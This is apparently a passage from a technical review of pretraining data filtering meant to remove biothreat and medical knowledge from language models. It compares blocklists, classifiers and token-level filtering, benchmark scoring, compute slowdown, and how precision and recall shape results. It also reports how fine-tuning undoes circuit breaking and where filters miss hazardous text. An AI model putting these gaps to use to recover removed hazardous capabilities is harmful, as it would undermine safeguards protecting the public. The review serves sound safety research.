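At this stage, the blocklist model dominates the unfiltered one on MMLU but not on the retain average. After annealing, the unfiltered model was off the frontier when measured by the retain average but on it when measured by MMLU. The forget score drops sharply at both stages, so that result is much more secure than any claim that filtering improves general ability.

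### One filter throughout, or a different one for annealing?

Four of the six finished models used the same filter setting in both stages: no filter, the loose classifier, the stricter classifier, or the blocklist alone. Each filter removes everything the previous one does and more, so these four models are the project's cleanest sweep of filter strictness.

| Treatment in both stages | Forget average | MMLU | Forget points lost in this step | MMLU points lost in this step |
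|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.66 | 44.92 | – | – |
| Loose classifier, 0.5 | 33.70 | 44.13 | 5.96 | 0.79 |
| Classifier, 0.0105 | 30.50 | 43.91 | 3.20 | 0.22 |
| Blocklist alone | 29.90 | 43.21 | 0.60 | 0.70 |

Both scores fall at every step, so none of the four models is better than another on both measures. The loose classifier removed 13% as many documents as the blocklist alone but achieved 61% of the blocklist's reduction in the forget score. The last step, which stops using the classifier to keep blocklisted documents, lowered MMLU more than it lowered WMDP. These results are roughly what one would expect if the documents with the highest hazard scores contain most of the hazardous knowledge. Some of the differences are small enough that repeated training runs might change the models' order.

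The model trained with the loose classifier is useful even though the one trained with the blocklist–classifier filter dominates it. Without it, the published results would jump from no filtering to removing about 5% of annealing documents, and readers couldn't tell that an even lighter filter achieves most of the effect of filtering.

The four models trained with the stricter filters also form a two-by-two experiment, with documents rescued in the main stage, in annealing, in both or in neither. Rescuing documents in annealing raised the retain average from 55.53 to 57.88 when the main stage used the blocklist alone, and from 56.22 to 57.37 when it used the classifier. MMLU rose by 1.61 and 0.75 points, respectively. The forget average changed by about half a point, up in one case and down in the other.

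The effect of rescuing documents in the main stage was less consistent. O'Brien and colleagues conclude that it generally reduces the damage to general knowledge. The retain average rose from 55.53 to 56.22 when annealing used the blocklist alone. When annealing used the classifier, it fell from 57.88 to 57.37, and MMLU fell by 0.91 points. Keeping more ordinary biology in the corpus shouldn't make a model worse at general knowledge, so these drops may be due to chance.

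If the annealing result holds up, a developer with limited time should focus on improving the filter's precision in the annealing stage. That stage is short and uses a lot of scientific text, so wrongly removing a document probably matters more there than in hundreds of billions of tokens of general web text.

In their blog post, O'Brien and colleagues say they were surprised by how little general knowledge suffered and now think underfiltering is a more common concern than overfiltering. The results on general benchmarks support them. The blocklist removed more than 8% of documents, many of them harmless, but the largest loss on MMLU was under two points. The case is weaker for a developer whose users need a model that is good at biology, because general benchmarks contain few questions in the near domain.

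### Which questions should count?

The choice of forget questions can also change which filter looks safer. The biology part of WMDP has 1,273 questions, and three large models could all answer 405 of them from the answer choices alone. O'Brien and colleagues scored three of their models on these "shortcut" questions and on the other 868.

| Questions | Unfiltered | Blocklist–blocklist | Blocklist–classifier |
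|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,273 | 52.79% | 39.91% | 41.16% |
| 405 shortcut questions | 73.33% | 49.14% | 56.79% |
| 868 others | 43.20% | 34.68% | 33.87% |

The stricter filter appears safer by 1.25 points on the full test, but the looser one appears safer by 0.81 points when the shortcut questions are excluded. The reversal comes from the 405 shortcut questions, where the two filtered models differ by 7.65 points, or about 31 questions. They differ by only about 7 questions on the other 868.

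The figures for the blocklist–blocklist model are slightly inconsistent. The main results give it 35.37% on the 868 questions, not 34.68%, and its two subset scores combine to 39.3%, not 39.91%. The reversal occurs whichever figures one uses.

Filtering lowered accuracy on the shortcut questions by 24 and 17 points, compared with about 9 on the rest. If the models had been relying only on tricks such as picking the longest answer, removing biology papers should have made little difference. Some of these questions probably allow a model that knows biology to recognise the one true statement among four without seeing what was asked. Dropping the shortcut questions makes the test harder to pass without knowing the subject, but it may also leave some real knowledge unmeasured.

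### Multiple choice and cloze scoring

A multiple-choice prompt contains the question and all four answers, and the model picks a letter. It can compare the options and rule out implausible ones.

In a cloze test, the model sees only the question. The evaluator runs it four times, once for each answer, and records how probable the model finds that answer's text. Longer answers usually have lower total probabilities because every token multiplies in another number below 1, so the evaluator corrects for length. If the correction counts tokens, the score of an answer with *n* tokens is

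score = (1/*n*) × Σ log p(token | question, earlier tokens of the answer),

and the answer with the highest score counts as the model's choice. Suppose a four-token answer has a total log-probability of −8 and a ten-token answer has −15. The short answer has the higher total, but the long one wins on the corrected score, −1.5 to −2.

The cloze format doesn't show the model the answer options. This makes the test harder and makes some questions unusable, such as those with "Both A and C" as an option. O'Brien and colleagues removed 197 such questions, leaving 1,076. Their cloze set therefore differs from their 868-question multiple-choice set in content as well as format.

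The two tests rank the filters differently. Blocklist–classifier has the lowest multiple-choice score of the four strictest settings, 33.99%, but the highest cloze score, 26.77%. Blocklist–blocklist has the lowest cloze score, 24.44%, but comes third on multiple choice. The forget average gives the two tests equal weight, which is a reasonable choice but not the only one. Each combination of forget and retain scores produces a different frontier:

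| Forget score | Retain score | Models on the frontier |
|---|---|---|
| Average of both formats | Average of four tests | Blocklist–blocklist, blocklist–classifier |
| Average of both formats | MMLU | Blocklist–blocklist, blocklist–classifier, unfiltered |
| Multiple choice | Average of four tests | Blocklist–classifier |
| Multiple choice | MMLU | Blocklist–classifier, unfiltered |
| Cloze | Average of four tests | Blocklist–blocklist, blocklist–classifier, classifier–classifier, classifier–blocklist |
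| Cloze | MMLU | Blocklist–blocklist, blocklist–classifier, classifier–classifier, unfiltered |

With multiple choice and the retain average, one model dominates all the others, so there is no trade-off. If cloze replaces multiple choice, all four strict settings are on the frontier and the developer has to choose between them. Only blocklist–classifier appears in every row, which is a better reason to choose it than its lead on any one pair of scores.

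Cloze scores can't distinguish the strict filters very well, because all four are within two points of the 25% expected from guessing. Removing more hazardous knowledge could barely lower the score. But on multiple choice, every filtered model is still 9 to 13 points above chance. Those points may reflect remaining hazardous knowledge, general biology that helps rule out wrong options, or test-taking strategies that still work after the shortcut questions are removed.

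Models from outside the filtering experiment also rank differently depending on the question format. Google's Gemma-3 4B scored 52.42% on the 868 multiple-choice questions, about nine points above O'Brien and colleagues' unfiltered model, but 36.15% on cloze, slightly below it. Seeing the options evidently helps some models more than others.

The filtered model seems to score lower on multiple-choice questions because it lacks the knowledge, not because filtering removed examples of the format. The extra training on multiple-choice questions was meant to test whether the format mattered. It raised the unfiltered model's score on the 868 questions by 2.07 points and the blocklist–classifier model's by 1.96, so it did not narrow the gap between them.

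### Fine-tuning as a possible third axis

O'Brien and colleagues also tried circuit breaking, which is applied after pretraining and scrambles a model's internal activations when it processes forget-domain text. They combined it with latent adversarial training, which strengthens the suppression by training against disturbances to those activations. EleutherAI reports that the unfiltered model with both methods has a forget average of 25.93% and a retain average of 56.43%, so it dominates blocklist–blocklist on these two measures.

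Resistance to later fine-tuning could be a third axis, and it would favour filtering. O'Brien and colleagues found that fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking, with or without the adversarial training, but did not change the filtered models' forget scores. Glarou and Jaggi report that actively suppressing the forget domain during pretraining, on top of filtering, more than doubled resistance compared with filtering alone.

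## What happens as the share of removed tokens grows?

The filters used by O'Brien and colleagues and by Chen and colleagues keep or discard whole documents. In a January 2026 paper, Rathi and Radford also filtered individual tokens. They trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, with medicine as the forget domain and biology as the near domain.

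To separate the two, Rathi and Radford wrote a definition that counted disease, virology, human physiology, drugs and clinical procedures as medicine, and left out public health, psychiatry, pregnancy and non-medical biochemistry. They based the list mainly on the topics in the medical exams they later gave the models, so the filter targets the material used for evaluation, as O'Brien and colleagues' blocklist does.

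### Scoring a token

A token's subject often depends on the words around it. "Virus", for example, may belong to virology or to computer security. Rathi and Radford therefore ran sample documents through Gemma 2 9B, a Google model, and examined its internal activity with a sparse autoencoder. This tool splits the activity into thousands of features, each of which responds to a recognisable kind of text. About 600 of the features were medical. A token counted as medical if it strongly activated at least two of them, or if it activated one even weakly and was next to a token already labelled medical. The second rule spreads the label across phrases such as "insert the catheter".

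For the full corpus, the team used these labels to train a classifier that needs much less compute. It is built on two 224-million-parameter models, one processing text left to right and the other right to left, so every token's hazard score reflects the words on both sides.

### Three ways to filter one sentence

Suppose the training text contains "The nurse will insert the catheter before lunch", and the token classifier flags the middle three words.

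| Method | What the model reads | What it learns to predict |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | The whole sentence | Every word |
| Document filtering | Nothing if the page's score exceeds the threshold, otherwise the whole sentence | Nothing, or every word |
| Loss masking | The whole sentence | "The nurse will" and "before lunch" |
| Token removal | "The nurse will", three placeholders, "before lunch" | "The nurse will" and "before lunch" |

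In ordinary training, the model's loss on a text is the sum of −log p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁) over all its tokens, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. Both token methods multiply each term by mᵢ, which is 0 for flagged tokens and 1 for all others, so the model isn't trained to predict the flagged medical words. Token removal also replaces each flagged token with a placeholder in the context for later tokens.

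This second step matters because a model can learn about a word without ever having to predict it. Under loss masking, the model still reads "catheter" when it predicts the words that follow, such as "before lunch", and training adjusts how it represents "catheter" if that improves the prediction. Token removal prevents this. When Rathi and Radford fine-tuned their 1.8-billion-parameter models on medical papers, the token-removal model needed about four times as much text to match the unfiltered model as the loss-masking model did, and about nine times as much as the document-filtering model.

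### From 3% to 50% of tokens

The main sweep covers 521-million-parameter models with 3% to 50% of tokens removed. Filtering is meant to raise medical loss, but it also raises biology loss as a side effect. Token filtering reached the same medical loss as document filtering with a lower biology loss.

The range includes filters that are clearly too loose and filters that are clearly too strict. Roughly a tenth of the corpus is medical. Glarou and Jaggi built their own version of the token classifier for the same corpus, and it flagged 9.2% of tokens at the threshold with the highest F1. If the true figure is 10%, a filter that removes 3% of tokens can catch at most 30% of the medical ones. When a filter removes 50% of tokens, at least four in five of those it removes are non-medical, however good the classifier is.

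Document filtering does worse because medical text is scattered across documents. Rathi and Radford's document classifier flagged 18% of documents for removal, but only half the tokens in them were medical. Only about 23% of all documents contained no medical tokens. One of their labelled examples, a page about growing vegetables in water, mentions *E. coli* and salmonella in passing, and a document filter has to either keep or remove the whole page.

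These figures give a rough limit on how much medical text the document filter can catch. About 37% of documents were more than a tenth medical, and the filter flagged 18%, so it kept at least 19% of documents that were more than a tenth medical. If all documents were the same length, the flagged documents would hold medical tokens worth 9% of the corpus and the kept ones at least another 1.9%, so the filter would miss at least a sixth of the medical tokens. Catching more would require a lower threshold, which would remove more harmless text for each additional medical token, whereas a token filter can remove a single medical clause and keep the rest of the document.

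Biothreat data also provide some evidence that a few tokens account for much of what a model learns. *Bergson* (2026), which presents a software library for tracing a model's abilities to its training data, describes an experiment on O'Brien and colleagues' blocklist–blocklist model. The team fine-tuned it on 130 million tokens, mostly from the WMDP papers, and estimated how much each token had helped it answer the biothreat questions. Filtering tokens by this estimate raised the loss on those questions by 0.062, compared with 0.003 for filtering tokens at random. The experiment did not compare token filtering with filtering whole documents, and a classifier that sorts tokens by subject might not select the same tokens, but the result suggests that there are influential tokens for a good filter to find.

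### An independent comparison

Glarou and Jaggi trained models with both kinds of filter on the same corpus, as baselines for their own method. They scored each model by its loss on exam questions, which is higher when the model assigns a lower probability to the text of the right answer. The table below shows the change in loss from an unfiltered model of the same size, and the last column divides the biology change by the medical one.

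| Parameters | Filter | Tokens removed | Medical loss | Biology loss | Biology ÷ medical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113M | Document | 20% | +1.39 | +0.49 | 0.35 |
| 113M | Token | 15% | +2.39 | +0.80 | 0.33 |
| 224M | Document | 20% | +1.24 | +0.30 | 0.24 |
| 224M | Token | 15% | +2.47 | +0.61 | 0.25 |
| 521M | Document | 20% | +1.37 | +0.40 | 0.29 |
| 521M | Token | 15% | +2.61 | +0.72 | 0.28 |
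| 1,030M | Document | 20% | +1.27 | +0.44 | 0.35 |
| 1,030M | Token | 20% | +3.04 | +1.01 | 0.33 |

Token filtering removed no more text than document filtering and did about twice the damage to medicine, but it also did about twice the damage to biology. Neither filter dominates the other at any size, and the ratio in the last column is nearly the same for both. From this table alone, a reader could conclude that the two methods lie on the same line, with token filtering just further along it.

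I don't think the table contradicts Rathi and Radford, because it never compares the two filters at the same medical loss.

Comparing the two filters at equal medical loss would require more document-filtered models. At 20% of tokens, Glarou and Jaggi's document filter already removes 99% of medical documents on their test set, and 55% of the documents it flags are not medical. Removing more would mostly take out non-medical text, so matching the token filter's medical loss would probably harm biology performance more than the table's ratios suggest. The table is consistent with an advantage for token filtering but doesn't independently confirm it, and each model comes from a single pretraining run.

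### Do larger models call for stricter filters?

In a second sweep, Rathi and Radford varied both the share of tokens removed and the size of the model. At each share, they used loss masking to train a series of models with up to 521 million parameters. Stricter filters brought the models closer to the ideal of high loss on medical text and low loss on other text, but only when the models were large enough. Stricter filters also raised the loss on non-medical text at every model size.

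The best share of tokens to remove depends on the size of the model. Under a strict filter, a small model loses a lot of general ability for the further reduction in its medical knowledge, while a larger model loses less for the same reduction. Rathi and Radford's explanation is that a strict filter removes nearly all of the forget domain but only most of the retain domain, and a large enough model can learn the retain domain from what is left.

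Some invented numbers show why this could work. Of every 100 tokens in a corpus, 10 are medical.

| Tokens removed | Medical tokens left | Other tokens left | Medical share of what is left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 90 | 10% |
| 12% | 2 | 86 | 2.3% |
| 50% | 0.1 | 49.9 | 0.2% |

Raising the share of removed tokens from 12% to 50% removes 42% of the remaining harmless text and 95% of the remaining medical text. A model that learns efficiently may learn enough from half of the harmless text, but not from a tenth of a percent of the medical text.

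The argument holds only if the surviving text covers the retain domain, though. A medical filter removes the harmless tokens that look most like medicine, so biology loses far more than history does. A larger model can make better use of scarce biology text but can't learn facts that no longer appear anywhere in it. In Glarou and Jaggi's table, the document filter's biology penalty barely fell over a ninefold increase in model size, from 0.49 at 113 million parameters to 0.44 at 1,030 million, with lower values in between. Rathi and Radford's own exam results at 1.8 billion parameters show a milder version of the same pattern, with token filtering slightly lowering biology scores and leaving other subjects unchanged.

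The argument also assumes that the developer won't run out of text. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) studies filters meant to keep only high-quality pages, in a setting where compute is plentiful and data is scarce, and concludes that with enough compute it is best not to filter. The developer can, however, repeat the surviving text. *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*, a paper on Apple's machine-learning site, reports that with some changes to the training recipe, up to ten passes over an aggressively filtered dataset could beat one pass over a dataset ten times larger. But those filters remove junk and keep better-than-average text, whereas a hazard filter removes good scientific writing that repeating the remaining pages can't replace.

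A better-controlled test of filter strictness against model size used protein sequences instead of language. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters. They treated proteins from viruses as the forget domain and all other proteins as the retain domain. Their four nested filters ranged from removing only proteins from viruses that infect humans to removing all viral proteins and their close relatives.

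At 650 million parameters, the narrowest filter removed 0.11% of the entries and raised the loss on viral proteins by 0.102 nats (units of loss based on natural logarithms). The widest filter removed 4.8%, or 42 times as many, but raised the loss by 0.161 nats, only 1.6 times as much. These are steeply diminishing returns, but the extra effect of the wider filters grew with model size, as Rathi and Radford's sweep suggests it would. The widest filter had almost no effect on non-viral proteins, where the loss stayed within 0.006 nats of the unfiltered model's at every size.

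Language models are unlikely to get such a favorable tradeoff. Maiwald and colleagues could look up which organism each protein came from, while a medical classifier has to guess where the boundary is unclear. Their average also depends heavily on retroviruses, the family that includes HIV. Retroviruses accounted for about 77.5% of the measured damage in a 3-billion-parameter model, and they dominate the group that even the narrowest filter removes. The share of data removed can be a poor guide to the effect when a model learns mostly from a small part of the data. The team trained each model once, and at 3 billion parameters it tested only the two widest filters.

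### Compute slowdown

A rise in loss is hard to interpret, and the same rise means more for a large model than for a small one. Rathi and Radford therefore convert it into compute slowdown, which is the filtered model's training compute divided by the compute an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss.

They start with unfiltered models of several sizes and plot each one's loss on medical text against its training compute, with both axes logarithmic. Loss falls roughly as a power of compute, so the points lie close to a straight line. A filtered model trained with compute C has medical loss L, and its loss falls between those of two neighbouring unfiltered models, (C₁, L₁) and (C₂, L₂). The unfiltered compute B that would give the same loss comes from the line between them:

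log B = log C₁ + (log C₂ − log C₁) × (log L₁ − log L) / (log L₁ − log L₂)

slowdown = C / B

Suppose two unfiltered models reach losses of 4.0 with 10¹⁷ operations and 3.2 with 10¹⁸, and a filtered model trained with 10²⁰ operations reaches 3.6. That loss lies 47% of the way along the line, so B is 10^17.47, or about 3 × 10¹⁷, and the slowdown is about 340. (Rathi and Radford's appendix writes the ratio the other way up, as B / C.)

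At 1.8 billion parameters, the slowdown on medical text was about 7,000-fold for token removal and about 30-fold for document filtering. The gap looks so large partly because loss changes slowly with compute. On the invented line above, where ten times the compute lowers loss by a fifth, a 30-fold slowdown corresponds to about 1.4 times the unfiltered model's loss, and a 7,000-fold slowdown to about 2.4 times.

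The two numbers also translate into model sizes. If the token budget grows in proportion to the number of parameters, compute grows with the square of model size. The document-filtered model would then predict medical text about as well as an unfiltered model with 330 million parameters, and the token-filtered model about as well as an unfiltered one with 22 million.

The second of these sizes is below the 61-million-to-1.8-billion-parameter range. On the same assumption, that range covers a factor of only about 890 in compute. A slowdown of 30 falls well within it, but a slowdown of 7,000 has to rely on a smaller unfiltered model (the paper lists a 13-million-parameter configuration) or on extending the line. It would be reasonable to treat 7,000 as "several thousand".

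Slowdown also grew with model size because loss fell more slowly with compute in the filtered models. If unfiltered loss falls as C^−α and filtered loss as C^−β, where C is training compute, the slowdown grows as C^(1 − β/α). Rathi and Radford found that β was smaller than α on medical text, so the exponent is positive. If β were half of α, a hundred times more compute would increase the slowdown tenfold.

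The filtered 1.8-billion-parameter models scored near chance on two medical exams. A language model judge rated token-filtered models' answers to open questions about health correct up to 20 times less often than the unfiltered model's. Asked how adults usually get botulism, the unfiltered model named contaminated food, the document-filtered model listed foodborne germs and toxins, and the model trained with loss masking cited bullying, peer pressure and social media.

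Slowdowns on other subjects can be far smaller. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) uses a closely related measure, the compute ratio. This is the fraction of a single unfiltered model's training run at which its loss matched the filtered model's, estimated by fitting a curve to the unfiltered model's loss. In an experiment with 26-million-parameter models and synthetic children's stories, filtering out one category of story gave a ratio of 0.65 on that category, equivalent to a slowdown of only about 1.5. A model can learn most of what it needs to predict a story about a deadline from stories about other things, which isn't true of text about treating a blood clot.

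### Starting the filter late

Rathi and Radford tested the effect of filtering only part of the training run by switching on loss masking at different points, in models of up to 521 million parameters. Starting 40% of the way through made filtering about ten times less effective, measured by compute slowdown. By then the model has already trained on a good deal of medical text, and further training on other subjects evidently doesn't erase what it learned.

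We can't check this against O'Brien and colleagues' results, because they filtered both stages of training for each of their filtered models. But the finding is a reason not to leave the long web stage unfiltered and clean only the short annealing stage, a shortcut that their two-stage design might suggest. Since most of the effect comes from filtering early, Rathi and Radford suggest that developers who want two versions of a model could train the filtered one first and add the removed subject later for trusted users, without starting from scratch.

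Active suppression, by contrast, seems to resist fine-tuning attacks better when it starts later in training. Glarou and Jaggi filtered throughout training and added occasional steps that made medical text harder for the model to predict. At 521 million parameters, an attacker needed 16.0 times as much fine-tuning text as with filtering alone when these steps began 60% of the way through, compared with 13.5 times when they began at the outset. However, the late start increased biology loss more, by 1.02 instead of 0.70.

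### Could the trend reverse in larger models?

Rathi and Radford warn that the slowdown from filtering might grow with model size up to a point and then shrink. The sample efficiency that lets a large model learn biology from a filtered corpus would also help it learn medicine from the few medical passages the filter misses. A very capable model might also pick up the missing knowledge from a few examples in its prompt. Rathi and Radford call for tests on models larger than 7 billion parameters. They add that filtering would still be useful after such a reversal, because a model that had to work out the forget domain step by step would produce more reasoning that a safety classifier could catch.

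Roland and colleagues tested the largest language models, ranging from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. As size increased, the gap between filtered and unfiltered models kept widening on the removed subjects and stayed small on the retained ones, with no sign of a reversal. But their setup favored filtering. In their experiments on real data, the removed subjects (virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp) came as separate, labelled datasets, so little should have leaked through by misclassification, and a reversal would depend on such leakage. They also didn't vary how much they removed. Rathi and Radford varied both the share removed and the model size, but only up to 521 million parameters.

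*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, an August 2026 review, still describes it as unclear whether larger and more sample-efficient models need increasingly extensive filtering. It also leaves open whether unsafe capabilities can emerge from harmless text that a filter correctly lets through, which a better classifier would not prevent. Protein models offer one piece of evidence. When Maiwald and colleagues removed only some virus families from the training data of a 650-million-parameter model, the damage stayed largely within those families, and training on the remaining viruses did not make up for it. Language models have more ways to fill a gap, because a cell biology textbook explains principles from which a strong enough model could work out some of the missing medical knowledge.

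## How do a filter's precision and recall shape the curve?

Low recall leaves hazardous text in the corpus, and low precision removes harmless text from it. Both measures are fractions, so a recall of 98% can leave a little hazardous text or a lot, depending on how much the corpus contained originally. Estimating what remains after filtering therefore requires that starting amount as well as the classifier's test results.

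### From fractions to amounts of text

Let *h* be the hazardous share of the corpus, *r* the filter's recall and *p* its precision. The filter catches hazardous text amounting to *hr* of the corpus. That text makes up a fraction *p* of everything the filter removes, so the share removed is

f = hr / p

Hazardous text amounting to *h*(1 − *r*) stays behind, in a corpus that has shrunk to 1 − *f* of its old size. The hazardous share left is

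h(1 − r) / (1 − f)

The filter also removes harmless text amounting to *f*(1 − *p*), and the corpus had 1 − *h* of it, so the share of harmless text lost is

f(1 − p) / (1 − h)

The formulas work for documents or tokens if every quantity uses the same unit. Here are two invented filters applied to a corpus in which 1% of tokens are hazardous.

| Filter | Recall | Precision | Tokens removed | Hazardous share left | Harmless tokens lost |
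|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide | 98% | 12% | 8.2% | 0.022% | 7.3% |
| Narrow | 80% | 85% | 0.94% | 0.20% | 0.14% |

The narrow filter leaves about nine times as much hazardous text, and the wide filter loses about fifty times as much harmless text. With a token budget of 550 billion, an unfiltered model would train on 5.5 billion hazardous tokens, a model behind the narrow filter on 1.1 billion, and one behind the wide filter on 120 million. (This assumes that the replacement text comes from the same filtered pool.)

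The narrow filter has a higher F1 score than the wide one, 0.82 against 0.21. But F1 doesn't reflect how much harm a missed token does compared with a wrongly removed one, and a developer worried about biological weapons may well prefer the wide filter.

A filter can make a corpus more hazardous. If a filter removes text at random, its recall equals the share it removes. The hazardous share falls only if *r* is greater than *f*, or equivalently if *p* is greater than *h*. Some quality filters do not meet this condition. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025) examined one that keeps text resembling Wikipedia. It removed 15% of sentences but kept 93.5% of those that other filters had marked as harmful, so its recall was 6.5% and the harmful share of the remaining text rose by about a tenth. A similar filter modelled on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, removed 45% of sentences and kept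 69.3% of the harmful ones, which raised the harmful share by about a quarter.

### Which mistake moves which score

To a first approximation, harmful text that the filter misses raises the forget score, and harmless text that it removes lowers the retain score. Improving recall at the same precision therefore moves a point toward a lower forget score, but the filter also removes more text overall, including more harmless text.

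*Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) tested the two mistakes separately, though in fine-tuning rather than pretraining and with unwanted behaviour rather than knowledge. Letting unwanted examples pass as clean increased leakage of that behaviour at every error rate tested, and more at higher rates. Flagging clean examples as unwanted changed leakage little. Leakage corresponds only to the forget axis, so the result is no evidence that false alarms are harmless overall.

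In pretraining the two effects are harder to separate, because a model learns some of what a biothreat test covers from harmless biology. O'Brien and colleagues' blocklist alone removed more documents than their loosest filter. The extra documents all had hazard scores below 0.5, and most were probably harmless. Removing them still lowered the forget average by 3.8 points and MMLU by 0.9. Some of the 3.8-point drop may come from removing hazardous documents that the classifier underrated, but general virology also helps a model rule out wrong answers about dangerous viruses.

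The average loss of harmless text understates the damage on the retain axis, because the filter's mistakes fall mostly on the near domain. Suppose that harmless biology makes up 8% of the corpus and accounts for four in five of the wide filter's false alarms. The filter wrongly removes 7.2% of the corpus, including biology text that makes up 5.75% of the corpus. Harmless biology therefore loses 72% of its text, while everything else loses 1.6%. Under the same assumption, the narrow filter removes only 1.4% of harmless biology.

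Removing the same number of tokens also does more damage to a small subject than to a large one. If a corpus has a million pages about football, losing 70,000 of them hardly matters, but a filter can remove every page that explains a particular laboratory method when there are only a handful.

### Precision falls when hazards are rare

Precision depends on the corpus as well as on the filter. If the filter wrongly flags a fraction *q* of harmless text, its precision is

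p = hr / (hr + (1 − h)q)

The wide filter has a recall of 98% and a *q* of 7.3%. If both stay fixed and only the hazardous share changes, precision changes greatly.

| Hazardous share of the text | Precision |
|---|---|
| 40% | 90% |
| 10% | 60% |
| 1% | 12% |
| 0.1% | 1.3% |

Forgetting this is a form of the base-rate fallacy, which psychologists have studied since at least 1980. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) discusses the fallacy for datasets that researchers build with a detector. It cites earlier work showing that precision-based summaries change with prevalence, while the ROC curve, which plots recall against *q*, does not.

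The published figures for O'Brien and colleagues' blocklist come from two test sets that are far richer in hazards than the web.

| Test set | Hazardous documents | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific papers and rewritten versions of them | 43% | 58.28% | 98.02% |
| The same, plus web documents labelled by Llama | 36% | 44.02% | 98.21% |

The second set adds 1,027 hazardous and 6,637 harmless web documents. The blocklist had flagged all of them, so it catches every hazardous one and wrongly flags every harmless one. These false positives account for the whole drop in precision. Only the scientific papers and rewrites actually test the 98% recall, because a hazardous web page that avoided the blocklist's terms could not have entered either test set. O'Brien and colleagues take the figures to suggest that the filter catches the vast majority of hazardous documents, which is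 plausible for papers but unmeasured for forum posts or lecture notes.

Precision on the real corpus has to be lower. The blocklist flagged 8.42% of the main pretraining documents, so if 44% of those were hazardous, biothreat material would make up at least 3.7% of a general web corpus. The labelled web documents give a better estimate. Llama classed 8,538 of 74,865 flagged documents as hazardous, or 11.4%. O'Brien and colleagues don't say whether they drew these documents at random, and a model's labels contain mistakes. But if the figure is about right, the hazardous documents that the blocklist flagged made up 0.96% of the corpus, and the wide filter in the invented example is reasonably close to the real blocklist.

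The blocklist flagged 53% of the harmless documents in the first test set, many of which were biology papers, but only about 7.5% of harmless web documents. Its precision was still lower on the web, falling from 58% to about 11%, because hazardous documents are so rare there.

### Estimating precision by hand

A developer can measure precision on the real corpus by drawing a random sample of the removed documents and having experts label them. If 48 of 400 are hazardous, precision is 12%, with a standard error of

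√(0.12 × 0.88 / 400) ≈ 1.6 percentage points.

Multiplying precision by the share removed gives the amount of hazardous text caught, here 8.2% × 12%, or about 1% of the corpus. If the share removed is measured in tokens, precision should be too, which requires sampling documents in proportion to their length and counting the hazardous tokens in each.

An audit in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) shows that precision can be very low. A classifier that Maini and colleagues built to grade web text for harmfulness from 0 to 5 gave the top grade to 1.0% of documents. Claude Opus 4.6 regraded 975 of those documents, agreeing with the top grade for 2.7% and grading 61% as benign. Typical false alarms were domain registration records, search-engine spam, source code and chemical safety data sheets. Experts might have given a somewhat different figure than a language model, but they would have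 had to disagree with Opus very often for the classifier's precision to be high.

The team accepted this because false alarms did little harm. Flagged documents stayed in the corpus with a short comment added, so a mistake only put an unneeded comment on a harmless page. A developer who removed the same documents would have thrown out a lot of source code.

Recall is much harder to measure this way, because the sample has to come from the text the filter kept. If documents follow the same proportions as the tokens in the invented example, a random sample of 10,000 documents kept by the wide filter would include about two hazardous ones. No team can label enough random documents to get a useful estimate. The *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* audit avoided the problem by covering only documents graded 3 or higher, so it doesn't measure hazards in lower-graded documents.

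To save expert time, developers usually screen for likely harmful documents before experts label them. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (2025) used a broad prompt to cut a million random web pages to about 50,000, and had two experts label a set of 491. Those 491 pages contain far more harmful material than the web does, so a filter's precision is higher on them than it would be on the web. Measured recall is probably too high as well, because harmful pages that the broad prompt missed had little chance of reaching the experts. Labelling documents just below a filter's threshold, or documents that a different kind of detector flags, can at least show where the filter misses harmful material.

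### Flipping labels at random

Rathi and Radford ran three experiments on how classifier quality affects the finished models. In one, they flipped a random fraction of their best token classifier's labels, so that some medical tokens counted as harmless and some harmless ones as medical. They then trained a series of models of up to 521 million parameters at each noise level.

A label is correct after this treatment if the classifier was right and the label stayed the same, or if the classifier was wrong and the flip corrected it. With accuracy *a* and flip rate *s*, the error rate is

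1 − a(1 − s) − s(1 − a)

The classifier's accuracy was 0.89, so it had an error rate of 11% before any flipping. Flipping a tenth of the labels gives

1 − 0.89 × 0.9 − 0.1 × 0.11 = 1 − 0.801 − 0.011 = 0.188,

an error rate of 18.8%. Flipping half of them gives 50%, at which point the labels carry no information.

Compute slowdown on medical text fell steeply with the first added errors and then levelled off, roughly following a power law. The arithmetic above suggests that the first errors had such a large effect because very little medical text remained before them, so even a small error rate added a lot in relative terms. Suppose a perfect classifier removes every medical token from a corpus in which 10% of tokens are medical. Flipping 10% of its labels reduces recall to 90% and precision to 50%, and raises the share of tokens removed from 10% to 18%. The medical share of the remaining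 tokens rises from zero to 1.2%.

Random flips are an imperfect model of a real classifier's mistakes. Real misses tend to be borderline cases, such as a passing mention of a vitamin, whereas a random flip is just as likely to let through a passage on how to treat a stroke. At the same error rate, random flips therefore probably let through more of the useful medical knowledge. They also spread false alarms evenly over history, football and biology, so they likely understate the harm to the near domain.

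### Comparing classifiers at the same share removed

In another experiment, Rathi and Radford used the six classifiers they had built, whose F1 scores on web text ranged from 0.812 to 0.894. The largest, a general-purpose model called ModernBERT-Large with 395 million parameters, scored lowest. A similar model with 65 million parameters, which the team had trained on educational web pages, scored higher, and a pair of 61-million-parameter models that process text in opposite directions scored higher still, at 0.880.

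For each classifier, Rathi and Radford chose the threshold that flagged exactly 20% of tokens, filtered the corpus and trained models of up to 521 million parameters. Better classifiers produced better frontiers. Models trained on the data they filtered reached high medical loss and low loss on other text at smaller sizes.

Classifiers should be compared at the same share of tokens removed, because precision and recall depend on the threshold as well as the classifier's quality. If each classifier used its own best threshold, one might remove 12% of tokens and another 25%, and a higher medical loss could come from the stricter setting alone. Rearranging *f* = *hr*/*p* gives *p* = *hr*/*f*, so precision is proportional to recall when *f* is fixed. If 10% of tokens are medical and every filter removes 20%, precision is always half of recall, and a classifier that catches more medical tokens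 also removes fewer harmless ones.

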